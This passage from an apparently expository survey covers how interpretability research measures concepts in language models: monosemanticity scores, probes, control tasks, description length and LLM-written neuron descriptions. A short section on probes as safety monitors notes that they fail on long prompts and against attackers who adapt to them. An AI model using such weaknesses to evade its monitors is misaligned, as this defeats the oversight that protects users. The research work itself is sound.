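Information about a concept can also be spread over several units that each contain little of it. To measure this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define a *niche impurity score*. They leave out the units whose correlation with a concept exceeds a threshold, predict the concept from the remaining units, and average the AUROC over concepts and thresholds. The pure version scored 66% and the impure one 72%.

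In their tests, impurity affected how *concept bottleneck models* responded to corrections. These models first predict labelled concepts and then use those predictions to produce an answer. Two such image models had similar accuracy but different impurity. When the researchers set randomly chosen concepts to their correct values, the purer model became more accurate and the other became less accurate, presumably because each correction also changed what the less pure model's units encoded about other concepts.

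### The feature monosemanticity score

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, designed a score for SAE latents in language models. It needs texts with and without a concept, in equal numbers, and uses decision trees, which classify a text through a series of yes-or-no questions about single latents. The *feature monosemanticity score* (FMS) combines three quantities:

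- Capacity a₀ is the accuracy of the single best latent.
- Local disentanglement is 2(a₀ − a₁), where a₁ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after the removal of the first.
- Global disentanglement is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy over a₀ as the tree uses more latents.

FMS = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

Härle and colleagues measure accuracy on held-out text. For a perfect FMS of 1, one latent must identify the concept without error and no other latent can help identify it. In their example, an SAE for Llama-3-8B has a capacity of 0.75, local disentanglement of 0.10 and global disentanglement of 0.79, which gives an FMS of about 0.34.

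They compared ordinary SAEs with "guided" ones, whose training adds a penalty that ties one chosen latent per concept to that concept's labels. The concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. They also scored a public Llama-3-8B SAE, trained without labels on 8.5 billion tokens, before and after fine-tuning it with the guided method.

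| FMS | Ordinary SAE | Guided SAE | Public SAE | Public SAE, fine-tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Private information | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

On average, guided training raised the score from 0.27 to 0.52, and an ordinary SAE needed 41 latents to match the accuracy of one guided latent. The labels used to train the guided latents also define the concepts in the test, which makes these results less surprising. On toxicity, the public SAE, which was trained without labels, did better than the guided SAE.

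The low end of the scale is also misleading. If no latent has any information about a concept, capacity is 0.5, local disentanglement is 0 and global disentanglement is 1, because adding more latents doesn't help. The FMS is then 0.25. For private information, the public SAE scored slightly below 0.25 even though its best latents were right 64% of the time. An ordinary SAE's 0.27 is therefore hard to interpret without the three quantities that make it up.

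Despite its name, FMS mainly measures whether a concept is concentrated in one latent, so it is closer to a measure of completeness than of monosemanticity. Two identical latents that both detect a concept perfectly could each be monosemantic, but they would score 0.5 because removing one leaves the other. Conversely, a latent that responds to both toxic language and chess moves would get a perfect score if the test texts contained no chess.

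### Calibrated concept profiles

All of these scores depend on which texts are labelled. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes that a study state the population of texts it measures, give its results in a defined unit, and report the smallest change it can detect. His example is OpenCoder-1.5B, a code language model with 147,456 neurons. The concepts are 188 elements of Python, such as the for loop, which he took from the language's grammar and its list of built-in names rather than choosing them by hand.

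A program generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains the element in its normal role, for example "for" at the start of a loop. Set B contains the same word in another role, such as in a comment, and set C is ordinary code. The program draws variable names, nesting, length and other surroundings at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files, and it records every choice. For each neuron, the profile is

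average of (x − μ)/σ over set A − average of (x − μ)/σ over set B

where x is the neuron's activation on the word, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation at similar positions in set C. A value of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two of its ordinary standard deviations more than it responds to the word alone.

Wilam generated sets A and B twice for each element, with different surroundings, and used the distance between the two resulting profiles as that element's noise unit. The median cosine similarity between the two profiles was 0.986. The median profile moved 8.6 noise units between the first two saved versions of the model, which were 1,000 training steps apart, and 3.6 units over the same interval later in training. Changes over 1,000 steps are therefore well above the noise, and dating them more precisely would only require more saved versions.

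An element's carriers are the 5% of neurons with the highest values for it. The carriers of "for" in a loop and of "for" in a comprehension, a compact way of building a list, overlap by about 25%. The overlap would be 5% by chance, and it is 87% when the same element's carriers are found again from a new draw of the same prompts. Wilam also set carriers to zero for 16 elements where the grammar dictates the next token. By the end of the main training phase, this raised the loss by a median of 0.40 more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, which is equivalent to cutting the correct token's probability by a third.

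Stating the population matters because the results depend on it. When Wilam gave the recorded surroundings different weights, the median profile moved by 2.3 noise units, more than twice the effect of a new draw. Two researchers with different but equally reasonable collections of code could therefore identify different neurons. Wilam's design also did not fully control the surroundings. Loops in set A had different neighbouring statements from loops in set B, and correcting for this moved the profile of "for" by 3 units.

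The method has so far covered one model and one programming language. It does not show that a neuron is monosemantic. Neurons that carry "for" are most common among those that also carry many other elements.

### Concepts that are missing or the wrong size

A unit can score badly because its concept isn't on the list of labelled concepts. Şenel and colleagues showed the size of this effect by repeating their test with random selections of 30 of the 110 categories. The score of the vectors they had built from the categories fell from 71.3 to 38.9, although the vectors had not changed. If the 30 dimensions whose categories remained kept their average score, the other 80 must have fallen to an average of about 27. The score of ordinary GloVe vectors fell from 12.0 to 8.4.

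A gap in the list can also raise a score. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studies small artificial networks in which the researchers know every concept. It scores each neuron by dividing the neuron's activation on its strongest concept by the sum of its activations on all concepts. A neuron that responds equally to month names and chess moves, and to nothing else, gets 0.5, but it would get 1 if chess moves were missing from the list. Nobody has the full list for a real language model, so a high score there means only that the unit is selective among the concepts on the list.

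The score depends on how finely the list divides concepts as well as on which concepts it covers. In their revised score, Şenel and colleagues counted part of a category as a concept if it had a minimum number of words. The same GloVe vectors scored 29.2 with a minimum of five words and 19.2 with ten. The minimum also affected how methods compared, since vectors trained with Roget's Thesaurus scored about the same as a simpler alternative at five words (65.2 against 65.0) but well below it at ten (45.9 against 54.0).

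FMS can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an SAE has twelve latents, each active only on the name of a different month. If the label is "month names" and all months are equally common, the best latent alone classifies 54% of examples correctly. Removing it makes no difference because the next is just as good, and accuracy rises steadily to 100% as the tree adds the others. The FMS is 0.21, lower than for an SAE with no information about months. The same latents would score 1 if each month had its own label and were contrasted with ordinary text. Härle and colleagues acknowledge that monosemanticity depends on how concepts are divided, and suggest splitting toxicity into parts such as hate speech and profanity.

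*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* goes further and argues that a monosemantic unit has to correspond to a single variable that plays a causal role in the model's computation, and that splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Reliably detecting a concept is not what makes a unit monosemantic on this view. Labels can't show that a unit meets the causal requirement, and the researcher still chooses the level of detail.

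Latents can also be scored without labels. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) describe each image by the set of SAE latents that are active on it. A latent's score is the average intersection over union of these sets for pairs of images that activate it. They tested the score only on models that process images. On text, a latent that detected month names perfectly could still score low, because month names appear in recipes, contracts and novels, which activate few other latents in common.

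## Can the information be read out, and how easily?

Scores for single units miss a concept that the model spreads over many of them. A probe can detect such a concept because it may combine all the numbers in a representation. The researcher freezes the model, runs labelled text through it, trains the probe on the resulting vectors h and takes its accuracy on new text as the score. A linear probe computes

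label probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

where training adjusts only A and b. A multilayer probe puts one or more layers of ReLU units between h and the softmax, so it can also use combinations such as "one unit is on and the other is off".

High accuracy can come from the probe instead of the representation. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from its vector can memorise a label for each word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps "walk" to "verb" regardless of its role in the sentence. A vector that contained only the word's identity would therefore appear to encode grammar.

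### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. In its *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in all sentences. The language model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

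They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, using English text with 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real tags but far better at memorising. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units barely lowers its accuracy, which suggests that the other 990 contributed little to the real task. Simple probes aren't always enough, though. In finding the word that another word grammatically depends on, a multilayer probe reached 92.3% accuracy against 89.0% for a simpler one, although the multilayer probe's selectivity was slightly negative.

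Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover there.

This explanation shows a weakness of the measure. The same probe scored 71% on random tags in one layer and 65% in the other, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks for a similar reason. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, learned random tags with 74% accuracy. It would have ranked last among the probes compared if they were judged by selectivity, but it ranked first on the paper's other test.

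The same selectivity score can also mean different things for different tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity over the training of two models. For the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint, because these properties depend on the sentence and are harder to decode than a fixed tag for each word. Its steady rise during training was still informative, even though the negative values themselves were not.

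Researchers now often adapt the control to the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning lead to success when transplanted. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among vectors at the same position, which removes this advantage from the comparison. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which is about counting characters in words, uses no control task. Its test set shares no words with its training set, so memorising words doesn't help.

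### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A good probe therefore shortens the message, but Bob also needs the probe to decode it.

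The *online code* solves this by having both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. They train a probe on those, use it for the next block, retrain it on everything sent, and so on through S blocks:

L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + … + log₂ p_{S−1}(block S)]

Here pᵢ(block i + 1) is the joint probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block.

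Take 800 tokens, half of them month names, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block costs 100 bits. Suppose the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block, 0.9 in the third and 0.95 in the fourth. These labels cost 0.322, 0.152 and 0.074 bits each, so

L = 100 + 100 × 0.322 + 200 × 0.152 + 400 × 0.074 ≈ 192 bits

With a different representation, the probe might learn more slowly and give probabilities of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.95, for a total of about 319 bits. The two probes do equally well on the last block, so a test at the end would not distinguish the two representations. Without any probe, the message would take 800 bits.

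Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a multilayer probe. Layer 0 consists of word vectors that don't depend on context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but they took far more bits to send than the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second version of the method directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and removes hidden units that add more bits than they save. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

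The method is still in use. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to compare how models encode speech sounds in different languages. Since more labels take more bits to encode, the paper reports a compression score, the code length without a probe divided by the code length with one.

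That score is misleading when labels are unbalanced. If one token in 500 is a month name, a probe that ignores the vectors and always gives "month" a probability of 1/500 needs 0.021 bits per token, about 1/48 of the 1 bit needed without a probe. A fairer baseline is the number of bits needed to send the labels when only their frequencies are known.

### Does a representation contain anything new?

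Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole attempt to separate what a representation encodes from what a probe learns. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's average loss per label can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of H(T | R). On this view, researchers should use the strongest probe they can train and shouldn't penalise it for memorising.

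But we then learn nothing about the model from this quantity. A representation is computed from the sentence, so it can't contain information about T that the sentence lacks. And if different sentences always get different vectors, which is almost certain with real numbers, no information is lost. The vectors of BERT, an early transformer, therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. The same would be true of an untrained network that gave every sentence a different vector.

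The usual reply is that what matters is how easily the information can be extracted. An encrypted sentence contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, a model's later layers can only use information in a form they can process. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reply and call for a rigorous definition of ease.

Their own results support it. They compared BERT with fastText's fixed word vectors in eleven languages. Uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either model's vectors, 0.39 bits with fastText's and 0.23 bits with BERT's. But in six languages, BERT's vectors left slightly more uncertainty than fastText's. This would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. The word's identity was evidently harder for probes trained on limited data to use in BERT's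 vectors, so even this estimate of information partly measures how easily the information can be read out.

Description length offers one definition of ease, but researchers still have to choose the kind of probe. There is a good argument for using linear probes in transformers. A neuron in a feedforward block first computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, so a single neuron could also pick up a property that a linear probe can recover. *Before the Choice* (2026) restates, for current models, the reply that probing aims to find out how existing information becomes organised and potentially used, rather than to find information that the input lacks.

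### How few neurons are enough?

A probe that uses thousands of numbers doesn't show where in the vector a concept is. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore limited linear probes to k neurons and varied k from 256 down to 1. For large k, they first picked the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They then trained a probe on these, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained the probe, and repeated this with smaller and smaller k.

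They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of cases detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A unit that is active on 25 tokens, including 15 of the 20 month names in a text, has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67.

The study covered more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many neurons responded to compound words such as "social security", but also to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, as superposition predicts. In middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broad contexts such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French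 text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

Larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons on average, though not always. For example, a small model may have a single neuron for text in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe limited to one neuron would then be worse at detecting capitals in the larger model.

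For the same reason, a probe that needs several neurons does not prove superposition. A probe for athletes may need five neurons because each responds to a different sport. Gurnee and colleagues point out that only one of the five should then be active for any given athlete, which researchers can check.

A high score for one neuron can also mislead. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet fewer than half of its activations were on these titles. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

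### How the whole space is organised

Probes test one property at a time. Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, instead measure how systematically a model maps sentences to vectors. They divide the range of each dimension into equal bins, count how many token vectors fall into each bin and compute the entropy of the bins' shares. Averaging over dimensions gives H(Y), which they scale so that 1 means an even spread and 0 means that all vectors share a bin. They define four measures:

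- Information is H(Y). Lower values mean that the model compresses its representations more.
- Variation is the average of H(Y | label), the entropy among vectors with the same label, such as all occurrences of one word.
- Regularity is the average of H(Y) − H(Y | label), or how much the label reveals about the vector.
- Disentanglement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the vectors with a label and all others, which is higher the less they overlap.

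They applied these measures to small transformers that translate questions about films into database queries. In the medium-sized model, information was 0.953 and variation for individual words was 0.900, which leaves a regularity of 0.053. Most of the spread in each dimension therefore comes from context rather than from the word itself. The model fitted its training data by step 1,000 but only began to succeed on new combinations of familiar words about 10,000 steps later, while its representations were slowly becoming more compressed. Training runs with more disentangled word pairs generalised better (r = 0.65), but this is weak evidence because there were only ten runs and several measures to choose from.

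Measuring each dimension separately is also a problem, because rotating a representation can change the score without changing its content. If four equally common vectors lie at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), each dimension has two equally likely values and an entropy of 1 bit. After the square is rotated by 45 degrees, each dimension is 0 half the time and 1.41 or −1.41 a quarter of the time each, so its entropy is 1.5 bits.

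In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) use an entropy estimate that doesn't depend on the axes. They scale every vector to length 1, compare each one with many random directions, and turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. They then average these probabilities over all vectors and compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. They use this to estimate how much a representation reveals about the input tokens and about the tokens that follow. Across 47 open-weight models, the ratio of information about the following tokens to information about the input tokens correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about which of two answers people preferred correlated more strongly, at 0.76. The models come from only six families, so they are not 47 independent cases. The measures also describe how a space is organised without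 showing whether a person could understand it.

### Probes as monitors

Companies now use probes to monitor models, and for this purpose a probe's errors matter more than what it has found. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitored model computes the vectors anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to Flash reduced errors further. Google DeepMind has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

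The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. If a probe averages its score over all tokens, a few harmful sentences in a long document hardly change the result. Taking the highest score instead helped, but the new designs did little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Because of such failures, recent evaluations focus more on how well a probe transfers to new data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad et al., 2026) evaluates over 2,000 probes trained to predict whether a model's answers are correct, with scores of 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when the training and test data came from the same dataset, 0.46 when it was trained on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 when it was trained on one dataset from a different task. The probability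 the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 in all three cases. Linear probes still worked when trained separately on each dataset, so the information was present, but its relation to the vectors differed between datasets.

A probe may also have learned something that often accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier probes that were meant to detect true statements but failed on simple negations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept their accuracy on later versions of a model, but flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful.

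Probes sometimes work under new conditions without retraining. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects when a model mixes up facts given in its prompt. In all six models tested, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. However, each test changed only one of these, and the changes were much milder than a switch to another task.

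### Readable but not used

A probe that transfers well still doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the cases where the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance. It concludes that the answer was present but the model didn't use it.

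*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains why such a gap is hard to interpret. Suppose a model always gives the first of two answers the higher logit, but the exact value of the second logit shows which answer is correct. A probe on the last layer would be right whenever the model is wrong, but so would a probe on the logits. The information would have reached the output without affecting the final choice.

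To find out whether a model depends on the information a probe has found, researchers have to change the model's vectors. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this in a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could recover many properties of the puzzles from the network's vectors, but deleting the directions the probes used had about as much effect as deleting random directions. Another method, amnesic probing, removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the same lesson from that method, that how well a probe performs need not match how much the model depends on the property for its task.

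## Can a written description predict when a unit is active?

With probes and lists of labelled concepts, researchers can only find properties they have thought of in advance. To avoid this limit, they have a language model read texts on which a unit is active and describe what the texts have in common. The description is a hypothesis about the unit, and a good one should predict the unit's activations on new texts.

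Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this method to neurons in GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to SAE latents. The steps are the same in both cases:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record where the unit is active.
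2. Show some of these texts to a language model, the describer, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give only the description to a language model acting as judge, and have it predict the unit's activity on other texts.

Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in one 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B were never active in 10 million tokens of text, so there was no activity to describe.

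### Simulation

Bills and colleagues had the judge predict a number for every token. The *simulation score* is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s and the actual activations a:

r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √(Σ(sₜ − s̄)² × Σ(aₜ − ā)²)

Here t runs over the tokens, and s̄ and ā are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations. The scale doesn't matter, so a judge that predicts 10 on every month name and 0 elsewhere gets a perfect score if the actual activations are 2 and 0.

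GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and judged them. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and few neurons reached 0.8, the level at which, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, a description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The method did worse on larger models. Scores rose when the researchers changed the activation function of the model under study. They also rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Stronger describers scored higher too, so the score depends on the describer as well as the neuron. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

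### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict a value for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this work is unnecessary for SAE latents. A latent is zero on nearly all tokens, so knowing whether it is on or off captures most of the variation. They ask the judge yes-or-no questions instead.

In *detection*, the judge reads the description and five short excerpts and says which ones activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, every excerpt activates the latent and has some tokens marked, either the tokens on which the latent is active or random ones. The judge says which excerpts are marked correctly. Both scores are the share of correct answers.

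Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent is active on the names of positions in American football. A judge could pass detection by choosing every excerpt about football, but fuzzing also requires it to distinguish "tight end", which should be marked, from "coaches", which should not.

On 600 latents, simulation scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Paulo and Belrose later compared fuzzing and detection with people's accuracy in the intruder test on 105 latents, and found Pearson correlations of 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection. Fuzzing is thus the better proxy for human judgment of these latents, perhaps because the intruder test also shows people which tokens are active.

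### The choice of texts

A detection score depends heavily on which texts the judge is given. Suppose a latent activates on dates, strongly for a month name next to a day number and weakly for weekdays and years. The describer writes "month names", and the judge predicts that the latent is active in any excerpt that contains one.

The test consists of 100 excerpts that activate the latent and 100 that don't. All 100 active excerpts contain a month name if they are the ones that activate the latent most strongly, but only 60 do if they come from the whole range of activations. Of 100 random inactive excerpts, 2 contain a month name. A stricter test could use inactive excerpts half of which mention a month without a date, as in "the October Revolution".

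| Active excerpts | Inactive excerpts | Correct answers | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Random | 100 + 98 | 99% |
| Whole range | Random | 60 + 98 | 79% |
| Strongest | Half mention a month | 100 + 50 | 75% |
| Whole range | Half mention a month | 60 + 50 | 55% |

All four rows use the same latent, description and judge, but the description looks almost perfect in the first row and barely better than guessing in the last.

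Using equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts also hides how common false alarms would be when active excerpts are rare. If the latent is active in one excerpt in 1,000, then 100 of every 100,000 excerpts activate it, and 60 of these contain a month name. A month name also appears in 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998 excerpts. Someone who used the description to find texts that activate the latent would be right 60 times out of 2,058, or 3% of the time, although the detection score is 79%.

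Paulo and colleagues tested each description on ten excerpts from every decile of activation. Descriptions based only on a latent's strongest examples scored lower on average than those based on a random sample, because they fitted the weaker activations poorly. Testing on the strongest examples alone would have hidden this difference. However, a describer given very mixed examples may write something too broad to be useful.

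### Rubric ratings and Claude 3 Sonnet

A judge can also rate how well a description fits instead of predicting activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had Claude 3 Opus look at texts that activated a latent and rate its description from 0 to 3:

- 0: The concept is irrelevant throughout the text.
- 1: It is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the marked tokens.
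- 2: It is loosely related to the marked tokens, or related to the text near them.
- 3: It cleanly identifies the marked tokens.

About 1,000 activations were rated for each of four latents chosen for their simple meanings. Strong activations fitted the descriptions very well, and weak ones fitted less well. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge seemed weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

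Like the intruder test, the rubric covers only texts on which the latent is active, so it can't show which cases the latent misses. Templeton and colleagues say it was harder to measure how reliably a latent responds to its concept, because it is hard to generate texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they showed that the bridge latent was the most active one on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

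The researchers then compared 100 random SAE latents with 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus described each unit and predicted its activations on new text. The latents scored significantly higher on average in this test, and also scored higher on the rubric. The researchers read examples for 50 units of each kind and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. For 82% of latents, the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered the neurons.

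Both kinds of unit had the same describer and judge, so a weak describer cannot easily explain the gap. Sparsity might explain it, because when a unit is rarely active, its description has less to cover. Paulo and colleagues tested this on open models by counting neurons as active only when they were among the most active on a token. This made neurons easier to describe, but they still scored well below SAE latents.

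### When the strongest examples mislead

The examples that activate a unit most strongly can be coherent and still give the wrong idea of the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels through BERT. For single dimensions of the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in each of the four sources.

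The Quora questions that most strongly activated dimension 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples began with the dates of events, and in novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. A describer that saw only one of these sources would have written a confident description that passed a test on more text from that source.

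Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for BERT's dimensions and in 14% of the sets of random sentences, but also in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions. On average, a dimension had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the vectors. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the space, and sentences that lie close together tend to be similar. The sentences farthest in any direction within a region are often neighbours, so they look alike even if the direction has no meaning. Not every pattern was an illusion, because particular words became steadily more common along some directions.

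Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because the top examples for its neurons came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. But mixing sources isn't always enough. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten values from two sources, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time, so the top examples in a mixed collection would come mostly from the source with the higher values. Sampling from each source separately and including moderate activations is safer.

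### False alarms, misses and effects

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions from Bills and colleagues, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 check whether those tokens fit the description.

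Only 64% of the phrases that fit a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the tokens that activated the neuron fit the description (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, while randomly assigned descriptions scored 0. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Huang and colleagues explain how a description that is too broad can still get a high simulation score. The score is based on ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

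The audit was stricter than the original claim in that it counted any activation above zero, whereas a simulation score of 0.8 is supposed to show that the description covers the strongest activations. This difference may explain some of the misses, but not the false alarms, where the description fits the text and the neuron isn't active at all. The audit also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and simulation score. This is weak evidence about the simulation score in general, because all 300 descriptions had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1.

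Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as "years", for example, a researcher can run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt containing a different year. If the neuron represents the year, the model's answer should change to match the other prompt. Huang and colleagues found little or no such effect. This shows that the descriptions are a poor guide to editing the model, but the test is demanding because many other neurons may represent the same information.

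Other descriptions are about effects from the start. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made the model write words to do with reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts that activated it. Their *intervention score* is

S = average of [log p(description | text written with the intervention) − log p(description | text written without it)]

where a judge model supplies the probabilities. Many latents with poor detection or fuzzing scores did well on this measure. Comparisons have to hold the strength of the intervention fixed, because a strong enough one makes the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe.

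### Is the describer or the unit at fault?

A description may score low because the unit has no simple meaning or because the describer missed it. Paulo and Belrose object to description scores because of this ambiguity, and because a person may recognize which texts activate a unit without being able to describe the pattern.

One way to separate the two causes is to change the describer and keep the same units. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents. They had a language model write texts from each description and measured how often the texts activated the latent. They also trained their own describer, which takes the latent's direction as input. During training, it proposes several descriptions, and another model writes texts from each. The describer learns to prefer descriptions whose texts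 activate the latent over plausible ones whose texts don't.

| Describer | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 54% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 56% | 44% |
| SAEExplainer | 46% | 58% | 54% |

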